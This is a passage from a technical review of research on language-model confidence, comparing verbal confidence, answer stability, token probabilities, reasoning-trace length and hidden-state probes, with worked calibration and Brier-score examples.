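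| Agreement is the best calibrated signal, followed by the probe and then verbal confidence | Failed: their ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, with no clear difference between best and worst |
| Features of the questions explain when verbal confidence departs from the other signals, in the same way across cells | Not supported: the pattern didn't repeat across cells |
| The base and instruction-tuned 7B models differ in how well their signals match | Not testable: the base model used essentially two confidence labels |
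| Probes can predict unstable answers at an earlier layer for recall than for reasoning, and in larger models | Partly supported: earlier for recall, but no clear effect of size |

Across the test questions, verbal confidence had a Spearman correlation of only 0.086 with the probe's predictions. The introduction also gives this figure for verbal confidence and agreement, but the appendix gives it only for the probe. Agreement and the probe matched moderately well in most cells, so verbal confidence was the outlier. The figure pools all the question sets, so we can't tell from it whether verbal confidence followed the other signals more closely for recall or for reasoning.

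When the researchers recalibrated the signals within each cell, the correlation between verbal confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Recalibration moves both signals towards the model's accuracy in that cell, so both become high for easy sets and low for hard ones. The correlation can then be strong overall but weak within each set, as with the averages that Zhang and colleagues compared.

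#### Three formats, three different ratings

In the first format, the model gave a number from 0 to 100, and in the second it chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". In the third, it could answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer, losing two for a wrong one and scoring nothing for a pass. The numbers correlated at 0.126 with the labels and −0.069 with the decision to answer, while the labels correlated at 0.247 with that decision.

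A ceiling effect partly explains this weak agreement, since 13,121 of the 15,000 confidence numbers were 90 or higher. But the models also declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90. Under this scoring rule, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above two thirds, so those refusals conflict with the stated numbers. Either the numbers were too high or the models weren't trying to maximise their scores. In both cases, a study of verbal confidence could get different results depending on which format it used.

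The disagreements between signals were also concentrated in a few cells. All 90 cases of excessive hedging came from two cells, and all nine cases of false certainty came from one. Within single cells, the researchers found no significant association between these cases and any feature they tested, such as a question's length or the presence of digits.

#### An early signal that word choice can explain

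A language model processes text through a stack of layers, so researchers can train a separate probe at each depth to see where a signal appears. In the pre-registered test at five depths, probes became informative earlier for recall than for reasoning, by about 14% of the model's total depth, but the result was borderline under a stricter statistical check (p = 0.052).

After seeing these results, the researchers ran a finer test at 21 depths. They defined the onset as the first of two consecutive depths at which a probe's AUROC was at least 0.65. The average onset was about 7% of depth for recall and 28% for reasoning, a difference of 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 33). This is stronger evidence than the first test, but the researchers already knew roughly what to expect when they chose the finer grid and the requirement of two consecutive depths.

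The onsets also don't fit a simple story in which harder reasoning needs more layers.

| Question set | Onset in each cell, as % of depth |
|---|---|
| PopQA, popular subjects | 5, 5, 5 |
| PopQA, less popular subjects | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| SimpleQA | 5, 5, 15, 15 |
| GSM8K | 30, 40, 60, 60 |
| MATH, easy | 5, 5, 40, 45, 50 |
| MATH, hard | 5, 5, 5, 15 |

The hardest mathematics problems had onsets almost as early as recall, and the researchers have not confirmed why. Without GSM8K, the difference between recall and reasoning falls to 13 points, with an interval that barely excludes zero (1 to 26).

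The researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a question and ignores their order, to test how much a question's wording could predict. At the onset depth, the probe did no better than this classifier in 9 of the 11 recall cells. For example, questions about a person's occupation might get more consistent answers than questions about a film's director, whoever the person or film is, and a classifier could learn this from the words "occupation" and "director" alone. The early onset for recall is therefore not evidence that the model has already computed whether it can recall the answer.

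For reasoning, the probe beat the classifier in 9 of 13 cells and tied in one, although one of the nine rests on so few questions that the researchers call it noise. Probes on deeper layers did better. In every recall cell, the best of 21 probes across all depths beat the classifier, though picking the best one exaggerates the advantage.

All these results come from one family of models with at most 7 billion parameters, and each cell had only 100 test questions. Grading was also slightly less accurate for reasoning. A manual check of 200 grades found five errors, and in all five the program had marked a correct mathematics answer wrong.

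### Why the best calibrated signal can be the least useful

The audit's ECE results make verbal confidence look at least as good as agreement. The Brier score shows what ECE leaves out. It is the average squared difference between the confidence f in each answer and its outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Lower is better. To split the score into parts, group the answers by confidence. Suppose a group has confidence f and a share a of its answers are right. Its average squared error is

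a(1 − f)² + (1 − a)f² = (f − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second is the error that would remain if the stated confidence exactly matched the group's accuracy.

Now let A be the accuracy over all the answers, and average over the groups, weighting each by its number of answers. The average of a² is A² plus the average of (a − A)², because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. The average of a(1 − a) is therefore A(1 − A) minus the average of (a − A)², which gives

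Brier score = average of (f − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A)

These three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

- **Reliability** is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** measures how far the accuracy of the groups differs from the overall accuracy. It is higher when different levels of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.
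- **Uncertainty** depends only on overall accuracy. It is highest at 50% accuracy (0.25) and falls to 0.09 at 90%.

Suppose two models each give 100 answers and get 40 right. The first states 40% confidence every time. The second states 80% for half its answers, of which 70% are right, and 20% for the other half, of which 10% are right.

| | Always states 40% | States 80% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
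| Reliability | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The first model has the better ECE but the worse Brier score, because its confidence has no resolution.

The audit's signals show a milder version of this contrast. All three signals were available for 842 test questions from ten cells, and 28% of the answers were right.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
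|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had about half the ECE of agreement, but agreement had twice the resolution. Agreement had the best Brier score because its resolution was 0.032 better than verbal confidence's, while its reliability was only 0.006 worse. The reliability difference is small because the calibration errors are squared. The ECE column uses 15 bins, and the reliability and resolution columns use 10. With 10 bins throughout, the probe's ECE falls to 0.034, almost level with verbal confidence at 0.033, but agreement stays at 0.068.

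The verbal scores in this comparison are recalibrated labels, which is why their ECE could be so low when the models' raw numbers were so often above 90. In nine of the ten cells, the recalibrated scores never exceeded 0.50 and stayed close to the share of answers that were right. Recalibration within each cell also assigns higher confidence to easier question sets, which gives a signal some resolution even if it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within a set. The resolution of 0.032 may therefore overstate how well verbal confidence does this.

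*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested reasoning models from two families and found that verbal confidence, without recalibration, had both a large reliability error and lower resolution than a probe. The formula that splits the Brier score into three terms is exact only if every answer in a bin has the same confidence. With ten bins, the formula's result was within 0.001 of the probe's actual Brier score, but was off by 0.003 to 0.006 for verbal confidence, because verbal ratings varied more within a bin.

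Raw Brier scores aren't comparable across problem types because the score's uncertainty term changes with accuracy. A model that always states its overall accuracy on a set as its confidence scores 0.25 if it gets half the answers right and 0.09 if it gets 90% right, even though its confidence has no resolution in either case, meaning it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### Calibration gaps depend on accuracy

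The calibration gap has a similar problem, because it changes with accuracy even when stated confidence stays the same. If a model always states 90% confidence, its gap is 10 points on questions where its accuracy is 80% and 50 points where its accuracy is 40%, so it looks far more overconfident on the second set.

Real results can come close to this. The five small models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* had gaps of 60 to 78 points on MMLU-Pro. If they had said 90% every time, with the same accuracy, their gaps would have been 61 to 74 points.

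*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered comparison of 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on six question sets. Overall, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, where their accuracy was much higher. This pattern could come from the difference in accuracy rather than from the type of question.

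Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary the difficulty of a task while keeping the type of problem the same. A model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the correct probability.

| Allowed error | Stated confidence | Actual probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
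| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

The models' confidence moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the actual probability, so they were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people.

Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's gap grew with difficulty. A slope of 1 means the gap grows by one point for every point that the best achievable probability falls, as it would for a model that always stated the same number. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so it behaved much like a model that always states about 80%. DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of only 0.05. The slope averaged 0.17 across the five reasoning models and 0.73 across the six others. It is more informative than a single calibration gap because it shows whether confidence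 responds to difficulty.

Another way to reduce the problem is to choose questions so that accuracy is similar for every problem type. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, did this by choosing questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of each set. Before answering, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with up to 32 billion parameters each stated how likely they were to succeed.

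| Models | Recall AUROC | Mathematics AUROC | Logic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Five open models | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When accuracy was roughly balanced, neither recall nor reasoning had a consistent advantage. Logic had the highest AUROC for the two closed models and the lowest for the open ones. Some logic questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so the logic scores partly reflect a different answer format.

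Kale asked for confidence again after each answer. The second rating was usually better, especially on mathematics, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't obvious from the question. But working through a problem can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE on logic problems rose from 0.34 before answering to 0.47 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. On TriviaQA, confidence changed less and calibration errors were smaller.

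Kale's comparison does not show whether verbal confidence follows answer stability more closely for one problem type than another. It measured confidence against correctness and used a temperature of 0, at which repeated answers do not vary.

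## The effect of answer length and reasoning length

The amount of text a model writes also varies with the kind of problem. A trivia answer may be a single name, while a mathematics answer often follows a page of working. Length can affect both verbal confidence and answer stability, so it can create a misleading link between them or hide a real one.

The lengths of three kinds of text matter. The final answer is what the user asked for, such as a date or a biography. The explanation is the reasons, background and caveats around it. The reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its reply, and many products don't show it to the user.

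### Longer answers contain more claims

A longer answer has more places where a fresh sample can differ. If an answer makes ten independent claims, and each has a 95% chance of agreeing with a fresh sample, the whole answer agrees only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It therefore looks much less stable than a one-claim answer, even though the model is no less sure of each claim.

Hedges also have more places to appear. The table shows what happens if a model hedges one claim in twenty completely at random.

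| Independent claims | Whole answers that agree | Answers with at least one hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 64% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |

If half of this model's answers contain one claim and half contain 20, the correlation between an answer's stability and the presence of a hedge is −0.62. Length accounts for the entire correlation, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model can identify which of its answers are unstable.

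Length can also make faithful confidence look unfaithful. Suppose an answer has nine claims that never change, which the model states without hedging, and one that appears in half the samples, which the model says has "about even" odds. The confidence expressed in each claim matches its stability. But the whole answer has a stability of 0.5 and an average decisiveness of 0.95, a gap of 0.45.

Length also affects token probability, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a total probability of 0.59 and a 50-token answer has 0.005. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean, which is the total probability raised to the power 1/n for n tokens and equals 0.9 for both answers.

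Dividing by length can overcorrect. If a two-token answer has one certain token and one with a probability of 0.5, its geometric mean is 0.71. Adding eight certain tokens of padding raises the mean to 0.93, although the model is just as unsure of the fact. Althoubi reports that Vashurin and colleagues showed that length still distorts uncertainty scores that are supposedly normalised for it. A study therefore still needs to check whether the normalised score rises or falls with length.

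### Scoring claim by claim

A better remedy for long answers is to score each claim separately, as Yona and colleagues' judge model does for replies with several assertions.

A model might reply, "Ada Lovelace was born in London in 1815 and, I think, had three children." Suppose the claims about London, 1815 and the children have stabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and decisiveness scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. The gaps are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so the reply's faithfulness is 0.9. If the claims vary independently, the whole reply has a stability of only 0.54. Comparing that figure with one score for the reply's tone would miss that the hedge is attached to the least stable claim.

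Claim-level scoring requires a rule for samples that don't mention a claim. If two of ten fresh biographies mention that Lovelace had three children and the other eight don't mention children, the claim's stability is 1.0 if only contradictions count against it, but 0.2 if omissions do too. Under the second rule, asking for longer biographies could raise the claim's stability even though the model hasn't changed.

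The judge must also decide which claims a hedge covers, since "I'm not sure of the details, but" could apply to the next claim or to the whole paragraph. Claims from the same reply are also rarely independent. A model that confuses two people may get every date and place wrong, so ten claims from one reply provide less evidence than ten claims from separate questions. An analysis that treats them as independent will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

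Researchers can also compare answers of similar length. In the example of random hedging, the correlation disappears once every answer has the same number of claims. Matching on length takes little effort and applies to any measure of confidence, but it leaves fewer answers in each comparison.

### Explanations around the answer

To measure stability, researchers usually extract only the final answer. If they then score decisiveness from the whole reply, the two measures cover different text. For example, the reply "Paris. You may want to check the visa rules before you travel" includes "may" but expresses no doubt about Paris. A model that adds many such remarks will look less faithful or more uncertain only because it writes more.

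An explanation can change the answer only if it comes first, but it can influence a confidence score at the end of the reply either way. A tidy justification may raise the score even if the model would have justified a different answer just as tidily.

An explanation can also leave out doubts that appear in the reasoning trace. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues describe a legal question that the open model QwQ-32B answered correctly, about whether a sentence on powers of attorney overruled an earlier decision. In its trace, the model wrote that it was uncertain because it had no details of the earlier case, but its final explanation argued for "No" without expressing doubt. Researchers would therefore find moderate confidence in the trace and much more in the visible reply.

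### What a reasoning trace does to the answer

A reasoning trace can make token probability a poor measure of answer stability. Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for the capital of Kazakhstan, and half of its traces end in "so it must be Astana" and half in "so it must be Almaty". In every run, the model then gives the city named in the trace a token probability close to 1, although the answer's stability is only 50%.

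Althoubi found a possible sign of this in Qwen3 8B. In a formula that combined six confidence signals to predict correctness, a high token probability for the answer raised the predicted chance that it was correct with reasoning off and lowered it with reasoning on. The 32-billion-parameter version did not show this reversal, so it may not occur in other models.

More reasoning can also make answers either more or less stable. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off and found that reasoning made wrong answers more alike. But Althoubi also cites Ghosal and colleagues, who made reasoning models continue past the point where they would normally stop. The extra reasoning made the models' answers more varied and less accurate. Comparing only short and medium traces could therefore show the opposite trend from comparing medium and very long ones.

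### Resampling one step at a time

The stability of a trace is harder to measure than that of an answer, because two traces for the same problem may take different routes, so the third step of one has no natural counterpart in the other. Gani and colleagues therefore resample individual steps, each from its prefix, which is the question plus all earlier steps. The model generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens from each prefix. A small judge model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, classifies each continuation as consistent or inconsistent with the original step, and the step's stability is the share that are consistent. To limit computation, they test at most 20 steps per trace and average the results.

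They also used two estimates that don't need resampling. DeepConf scores each point in the trace from its five most probable tokens, and the score is high when one of them dominates. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) scores each step by combining the probabilities of its tokens with information from the model's hidden states. It then adds 40% of the new step's score to 60% of the running score, so low confidence in early steps carries over to later ones.

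Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how decisive each step sounded. It scored each step as a whole instead of splitting it into claims, because Gani and colleagues were more interested in the reasoning process than in the facts it mentions.

Five of the study's seven models are reasoning models: the full DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-8B (an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces), QwQ-32B, and reasoning-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The other two are the instruction-tuned versions of the same Llama and Qwen models. The five datasets are AIME, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), HLE (expert questions on many subjects), LegalBench (legal reasoning) and MuSR (stories that require several steps of inference). The main results, for DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, cover all five datasets.

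Across whole traces, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.63 with DeepConf, but only 0.10 with the stability of the resampled steps. Across individual steps, the correlations were 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and 0.16 with stability. The measured link between a model's words and its internal confidence therefore depends heavily on how that confidence is estimated.

The hedges themselves may produce part of DeepConf's high correlation. Words such as "maybe" and "wait" often appear where a model's token probabilities are widely spread. Because the DeepConf score includes those tokens, a step that contains them will tend to score lower, and it will also sound less decisive. The correlation could therefore be substantial even if hedges only weakly predict whether the model would reach the same conclusion again.

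The low correlation for resampling is also hard to interpret. Ten samples and a small judge model add noise, which weakens any correlation. More importantly, the steps can be stable on average when the final answer isn't. Suppose the first of 20 steps picks one of two methods at random, and the other 19 steps follow automatically. The first step has a stability of 0.5 and the others 1.0, so the average is 0.975. But if the two methods lead to different answers, the final answer has a stability of only 0.5. The 0.10 correlation therefore doesn't directly test whether verbal confidence follows answer stability.

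An example from MuSR shows how trace length can affect step stability. Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. QwQ-32B wrote three steps, gave the wrong answer (the dashboard) and had a step stability of 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-8B wrote 147 steps, gave the right answer and had a step stability of 0.54. The wording of the two traces was about equally decisive, scoring 0.67 and 0.70. Long deliberation can go in many directions at each point, so its steps may look unstable even when it leads to a good answer.

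Across all traces, Gani and colleagues saw no simple rise or fall in faithfulness with length. They judged this from plots and did not report a correlation coefficient. On AIME, many of DeepSeek-R1-8B's traces ended near the limit of 20,380 tokens, so it is unclear how long they would have been without it.

### Longer traces that sound less sure

Gani and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with the versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the instruction-tuned model and the second is for its reasoning-tuned version.

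| Model and test | Median tokens | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 1,300 → 9,900 | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 800 → 7,300 | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, AIME | 900 → 9,600 | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 800 → 8,100 | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

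Reasoning training made the outputs roughly ten times as long and much less decisive. RCC barely changed. DeepConf rose for Llama, and for Qwen it fell less than half as much as decisiveness did. Gani and colleagues conclude that the models learned to sound more cautious without becoming less confident internally. The training traces came from another model, so Llama and Qwen may have copied its frequent use of "wait" and "maybe" along with its methods.

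This comparison has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't include resampling, so the reasoning-tuned models' answers or steps may have become less stable without affecting RCC or DeepConf. Second, the researchers took the steps from the reasoning trace when a model marked one off and from the full reply otherwise, so they were probably comparing one model's working notes with another's finished explanation. People hedge more in rough notes than in a final report. Scoring the reasoning-tuned models' final replies instead would show how much of the difference remains.

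The gaps between decisiveness and DeepConf are also hard to interpret, because DeepConf isn't a probability. The researchers average the negative logarithms of the five token probabilities, divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. If the top token has a probability of 0.96 and the next four have 0.01 each, the score is only 0.46. Faithfulness scores that subtract DeepConf from decisiveness, including the study's version of cMFG, therefore depend partly on the choice of 8 as the divisor. That choice doesn't affect the rank correlations, except where the cap creates ties.

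Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B are reasoning models with the same base model, but in a smaller comparison, Qwen3 8B sounded much less sure than its DeepConf scores implied, while DeepSeek-R1-8B's decisiveness and DeepConf scores were much closer together. How much a reasoning model hedges therefore depends on the style it learned as well as on how long it reasons.

### Could a reader recover the score?

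Other studies suggest that reasoning improves self-reported confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons across six datasets. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on reasoning traces can improve the calibration of stated confidence.

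These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Gani and colleagues, who compared the tone of the reasoning trace with internal estimates rather than with correctness. A model can hedge throughout its reasoning and still give a sensible confidence score at the end.

A 2025 experiment with DeepSeek offers a possible explanation for the improvement. The researchers suspected that semantic entropy works well because drawing many samples explores the range of answers a model might give, which a quick verbal score doesn't do. They therefore forced DeepSeek to write a long chain of thought before its final answer, and its verbal scores became much more reliable, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning.

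The researchers then gave the chain of thought to a separate model with no access to DeepSeek's internal state. That model produced confidence scores very similar to DeepSeek's.

Suppose a model is reasoning about who directed an obscure film. In its trace, it names one director, then a second, then returns to the first with "but it could also be" a third. A reader can see that the model has several candidates and no strong reason to choose between them. If the model then gives a low confidence score, it may be summarising those alternatives. It could produce the score from the text alone, without private access to its own state.

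This also suggests how verbal confidence could follow answer stability. When a model lists alternatives, it does something similar to resampling within a single reply, and its final score reflects how much the alternatives vary. Unlike fresh samples, though, each alternative depends on the text before it, so a model that mentions a wrong answer early may keep returning to it.

The model may still have private access to its own uncertainty, even though the reader succeeds without it. That uncertainty may determine which alternatives appear in the trace, and it may also directly affect the score the model states. If the trace and the internal uncertainty carry the same information, a reader who sees only the text will do about as well as the model.

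### Trace length as a measure of uncertainty

If uncertain models explore more alternatives, their reasoning traces should be longer. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) examined whether trace length alone can separate right answers from wrong ones, treating a shorter trace as a sign of higher confidence. They tested six reasoning models derived from Qwen 2.5, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion, on ten datasets.

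For every model, the AUROC of trace length, averaged over datasets and prompts, was within two or three points (on a scale of 100) of the AUROC of verbal confidence. The two signals were only loosely correlated, and at any given level of verbal confidence, trace length still helped predict whether the answer was right. Devic and colleagues put both measures on a common scale and added them. For the 32-billion-parameter models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 tests.

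To explain why length works, they looked at "forking tokens", tokens where a model's next-token probabilities tend to be widely spread. Many are hedges, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait". For two reasoning models, the median rank correlation between a trace's length and its number of forking tokens was well above 0.8.

Counting these tokens also predicted errors about as well as length did. For OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROC was 0.728 for length, 0.738 for the count of the 50 most uncertain tokens and 0.724 for the best single token on each dataset. That token was "maybe" on seven of the ten datasets. The single-token result is slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best token after seeing the scores.

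Devic and colleagues tested whether the length of a reasoning trace merely reflects the difficulty of the question. They gave OpenThinker2-32B 10,000 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had rated for difficulty. Within each difficulty level, both trace length and verbal confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but GPT-4o's ratings are coarse, and problems at the same level can still differ in how hard they are for OpenThinker2-32B.

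GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, may teach a model to write more when it is wrong. It divides the reward or penalty for a reply by the reply's length, so a long wrong reply receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. To test for this side effect, the researchers also trained Qwen 2.5 7B with GRPO and with a version that leaves out the division.

| Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC of trace length | AUROC of verbal confidence |
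|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| After GRPO | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| After GRPO without the division | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Trace length improved by about the same amount either way, so the division can't be the whole explanation, though the improvement was small. Verbal confidence got worse under both methods, which makes it harder to claim that reinforcement learning improves self-report in general.

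Althoubi disputes a broader claim by Devic and colleagues, that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, a set of open-ended mathematics problems, the AUROC of output length averaged 0.87 for four reasoning models and 0.88 for four models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. Gemma 3 27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest value. Length was a much weaker signal on multiple-choice tests, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.80.

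Althoubi argues that length can be informative only if it varies. Non-reasoning models give short, similar replies to most multiple-choice questions but write long solutions to hard mathematics problems. This explains much of the disagreement, although Devic and colleagues' datasets also included open-ended trivia. Length also transfers poorly between tests. In all eight of Althoubi's models, its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 on tests other than MATH-500. *SELFDOUBT* similarly describes both trace length and verbal confidence as inconsistent across models, and proposes comparing how much a trace hedges with how much it explicitly checks.

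### When length is part of the mechanism

Hedge counts show why length is hard to separate from uncertainty. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, Althoubi found that the number of hedges predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that output length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the count by length instead gave 0.61. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts mostly measure length.

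*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found some evidence that wrong attempts contain more hedges than right ones, using regressions that controlled for length, the model and the particular problem. In a set of puzzles called H-ARC, wrong attempts had about 0.44 more hedges per 1,000 characters. In a second task, the estimate was also positive but too uncertain to support a conclusion (p = 0.33).

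Even if the link between verbal confidence and answer stability disappeared completely after adjusting for length, there would be two possible explanations. A hard problem may need more steps, and longer text has more room for hedges. In that case, length produces a misleading link, and researchers should remove its effect. But a model may also write "maybe" because two answers are almost equally likely, and then spend another paragraph on the second one. Its uncertainty makes the trace longer, and the extra alternatives lower its stated confidence. Length is then part of how uncertainty affects wording, so a regression that holds length fixed could erase a real link.

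Lengthening a trace without adding alternatives can help separate these explanations. *U-Space* (2026) found that on four benchmarks, the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one, although the lengths overlapped a lot. It then kept the question and answer fixed and extended the reasoning with text that shouldn't change the model's certainty. Internal uncertainty estimates still changed, and some moved in opposite directions. *U-Space* attributes this to the different ways they combine values along the trace, much as padding lowers the total probability of a text but can raise the average probability per token.

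The same intervention could test whether length itself affects verbal confidence. It does if uninformative padding lowers the model's stated confidence. If only added alternatives lower it, the model is responding to the content of the trace.

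## What the model represents before and after it answers

A model may carry information about its own uncertainty that its output does not express. Researchers look for this information in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token and updates layer by layer. The hidden state at a token can reflect only that token and the text before it, so what researchers can find depends on which token they examine.

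### Three moments

| Moment | What the state could contain | What it can't contain |
|---|---|---|
| After the question | How hard the question looks, and how widely the answers will spread | Which answer the sampling routine will draw |
| Just after the answer | How well this answer fits the question, and how likely the model was to give it | The wording of a confidence request that comes later |
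| When the user asks for confidence | All of the above, plus the scale and wording of the request | Which number the sampling routine will draw |

Suppose a model names Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan in 80% of runs and Almaty in 20%, so the answers have stabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The model's pre-answer state is the same in every run, so it can encode this split but not which city comes next. The best single prediction of the coming answer's stability from that state is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the model states 80% confidence after Astana and 20% after Almaty, only the post-answer state can explain the difference. At temperature 0, the pre-answer state could in principle contain the answer too.

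*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls this weighted average the answer concentration, and tests whether a linear probe of the pre-answer state can rank new questions by it. In every model and task, the probe ordered pairs of questions correctly more often than chance. Pre-answer states therefore carry some information about how much the answers will vary, though this information may come from general features of the question.

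### Building a probe for future stability

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, set out a method that many later studies resemble:

1. The model answers each question at a low temperature, and the researchers save its hidden states at the last token before the answer and the last token of the answer.
2. They sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and calculate their semantic entropy.
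3. They divide the questions into high and low entropy, choosing the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. They train a logistic regression to predict the group from a saved state.

The regression multiplies each number in the state h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training the probe requires sampled answers, but it doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. Once trained, the probe can estimate the spread of answers to a new question from a single hidden state.

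Kossen and colleagues' probes at the end of short answers predicted high entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95 in Llama 2 7B and 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Probes of the pre-answer state did only slightly worse. On question types not used in training, the entropy probes also predicted wrong answers better than probes trained directly on correctness, by an average of 2 to 11 AUROC points depending on the model and answer length. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to predict because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world.

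On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the probe for Llama 2 7B had a suspiciously high AUROC, even in the early layers. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy. The probe could do well just by detecting that kind of question.

To check for such shortcuts, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't rely only on the question's topic. But any added passage changes the hidden state, so an equally long passage without the answer would be a useful control.

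Answer stability doesn't reveal errors that a model makes consistently, and even a good probe has the same limitation. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, for example, couldn't detect these errors.

### What a probe has to beat

If each hidden state has 2,048 numbers and there are only 300 training questions, a linear probe can almost always separate the questions perfectly, whatever their labels, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the hidden states encode the label. Researchers therefore test the probe on new questions and compare its score with those of probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. This comparison is especially important when they report the best of many layers, because the highest of many scores will be above 0.5 by chance alone.

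Another check is to run the probe at the embedding layer. The last token of the prompt hasn't taken in anything from the question before the first layer of processing, so the probe should perform close to chance. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, the audit of Qwen 2.5 models, required an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6 here and dropped a cell that scored 0.634. The researchers also caught a bug in an early version of their code, which kept recording after the model began to answer and would have given a supposedly pre-answer probe information from the answer itself.

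The hardest baseline for a probe to beat is often one that uses only the question. In the audit, a bag-of-words classifier matched most of the early probes for factual recall. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of Qwen3-1.7B, compared its probes with four baselines. The first used the words of the question, the second used numerical features of its text, the third added the subject area to those features, and the fourth also added a human label for expected difficulty.

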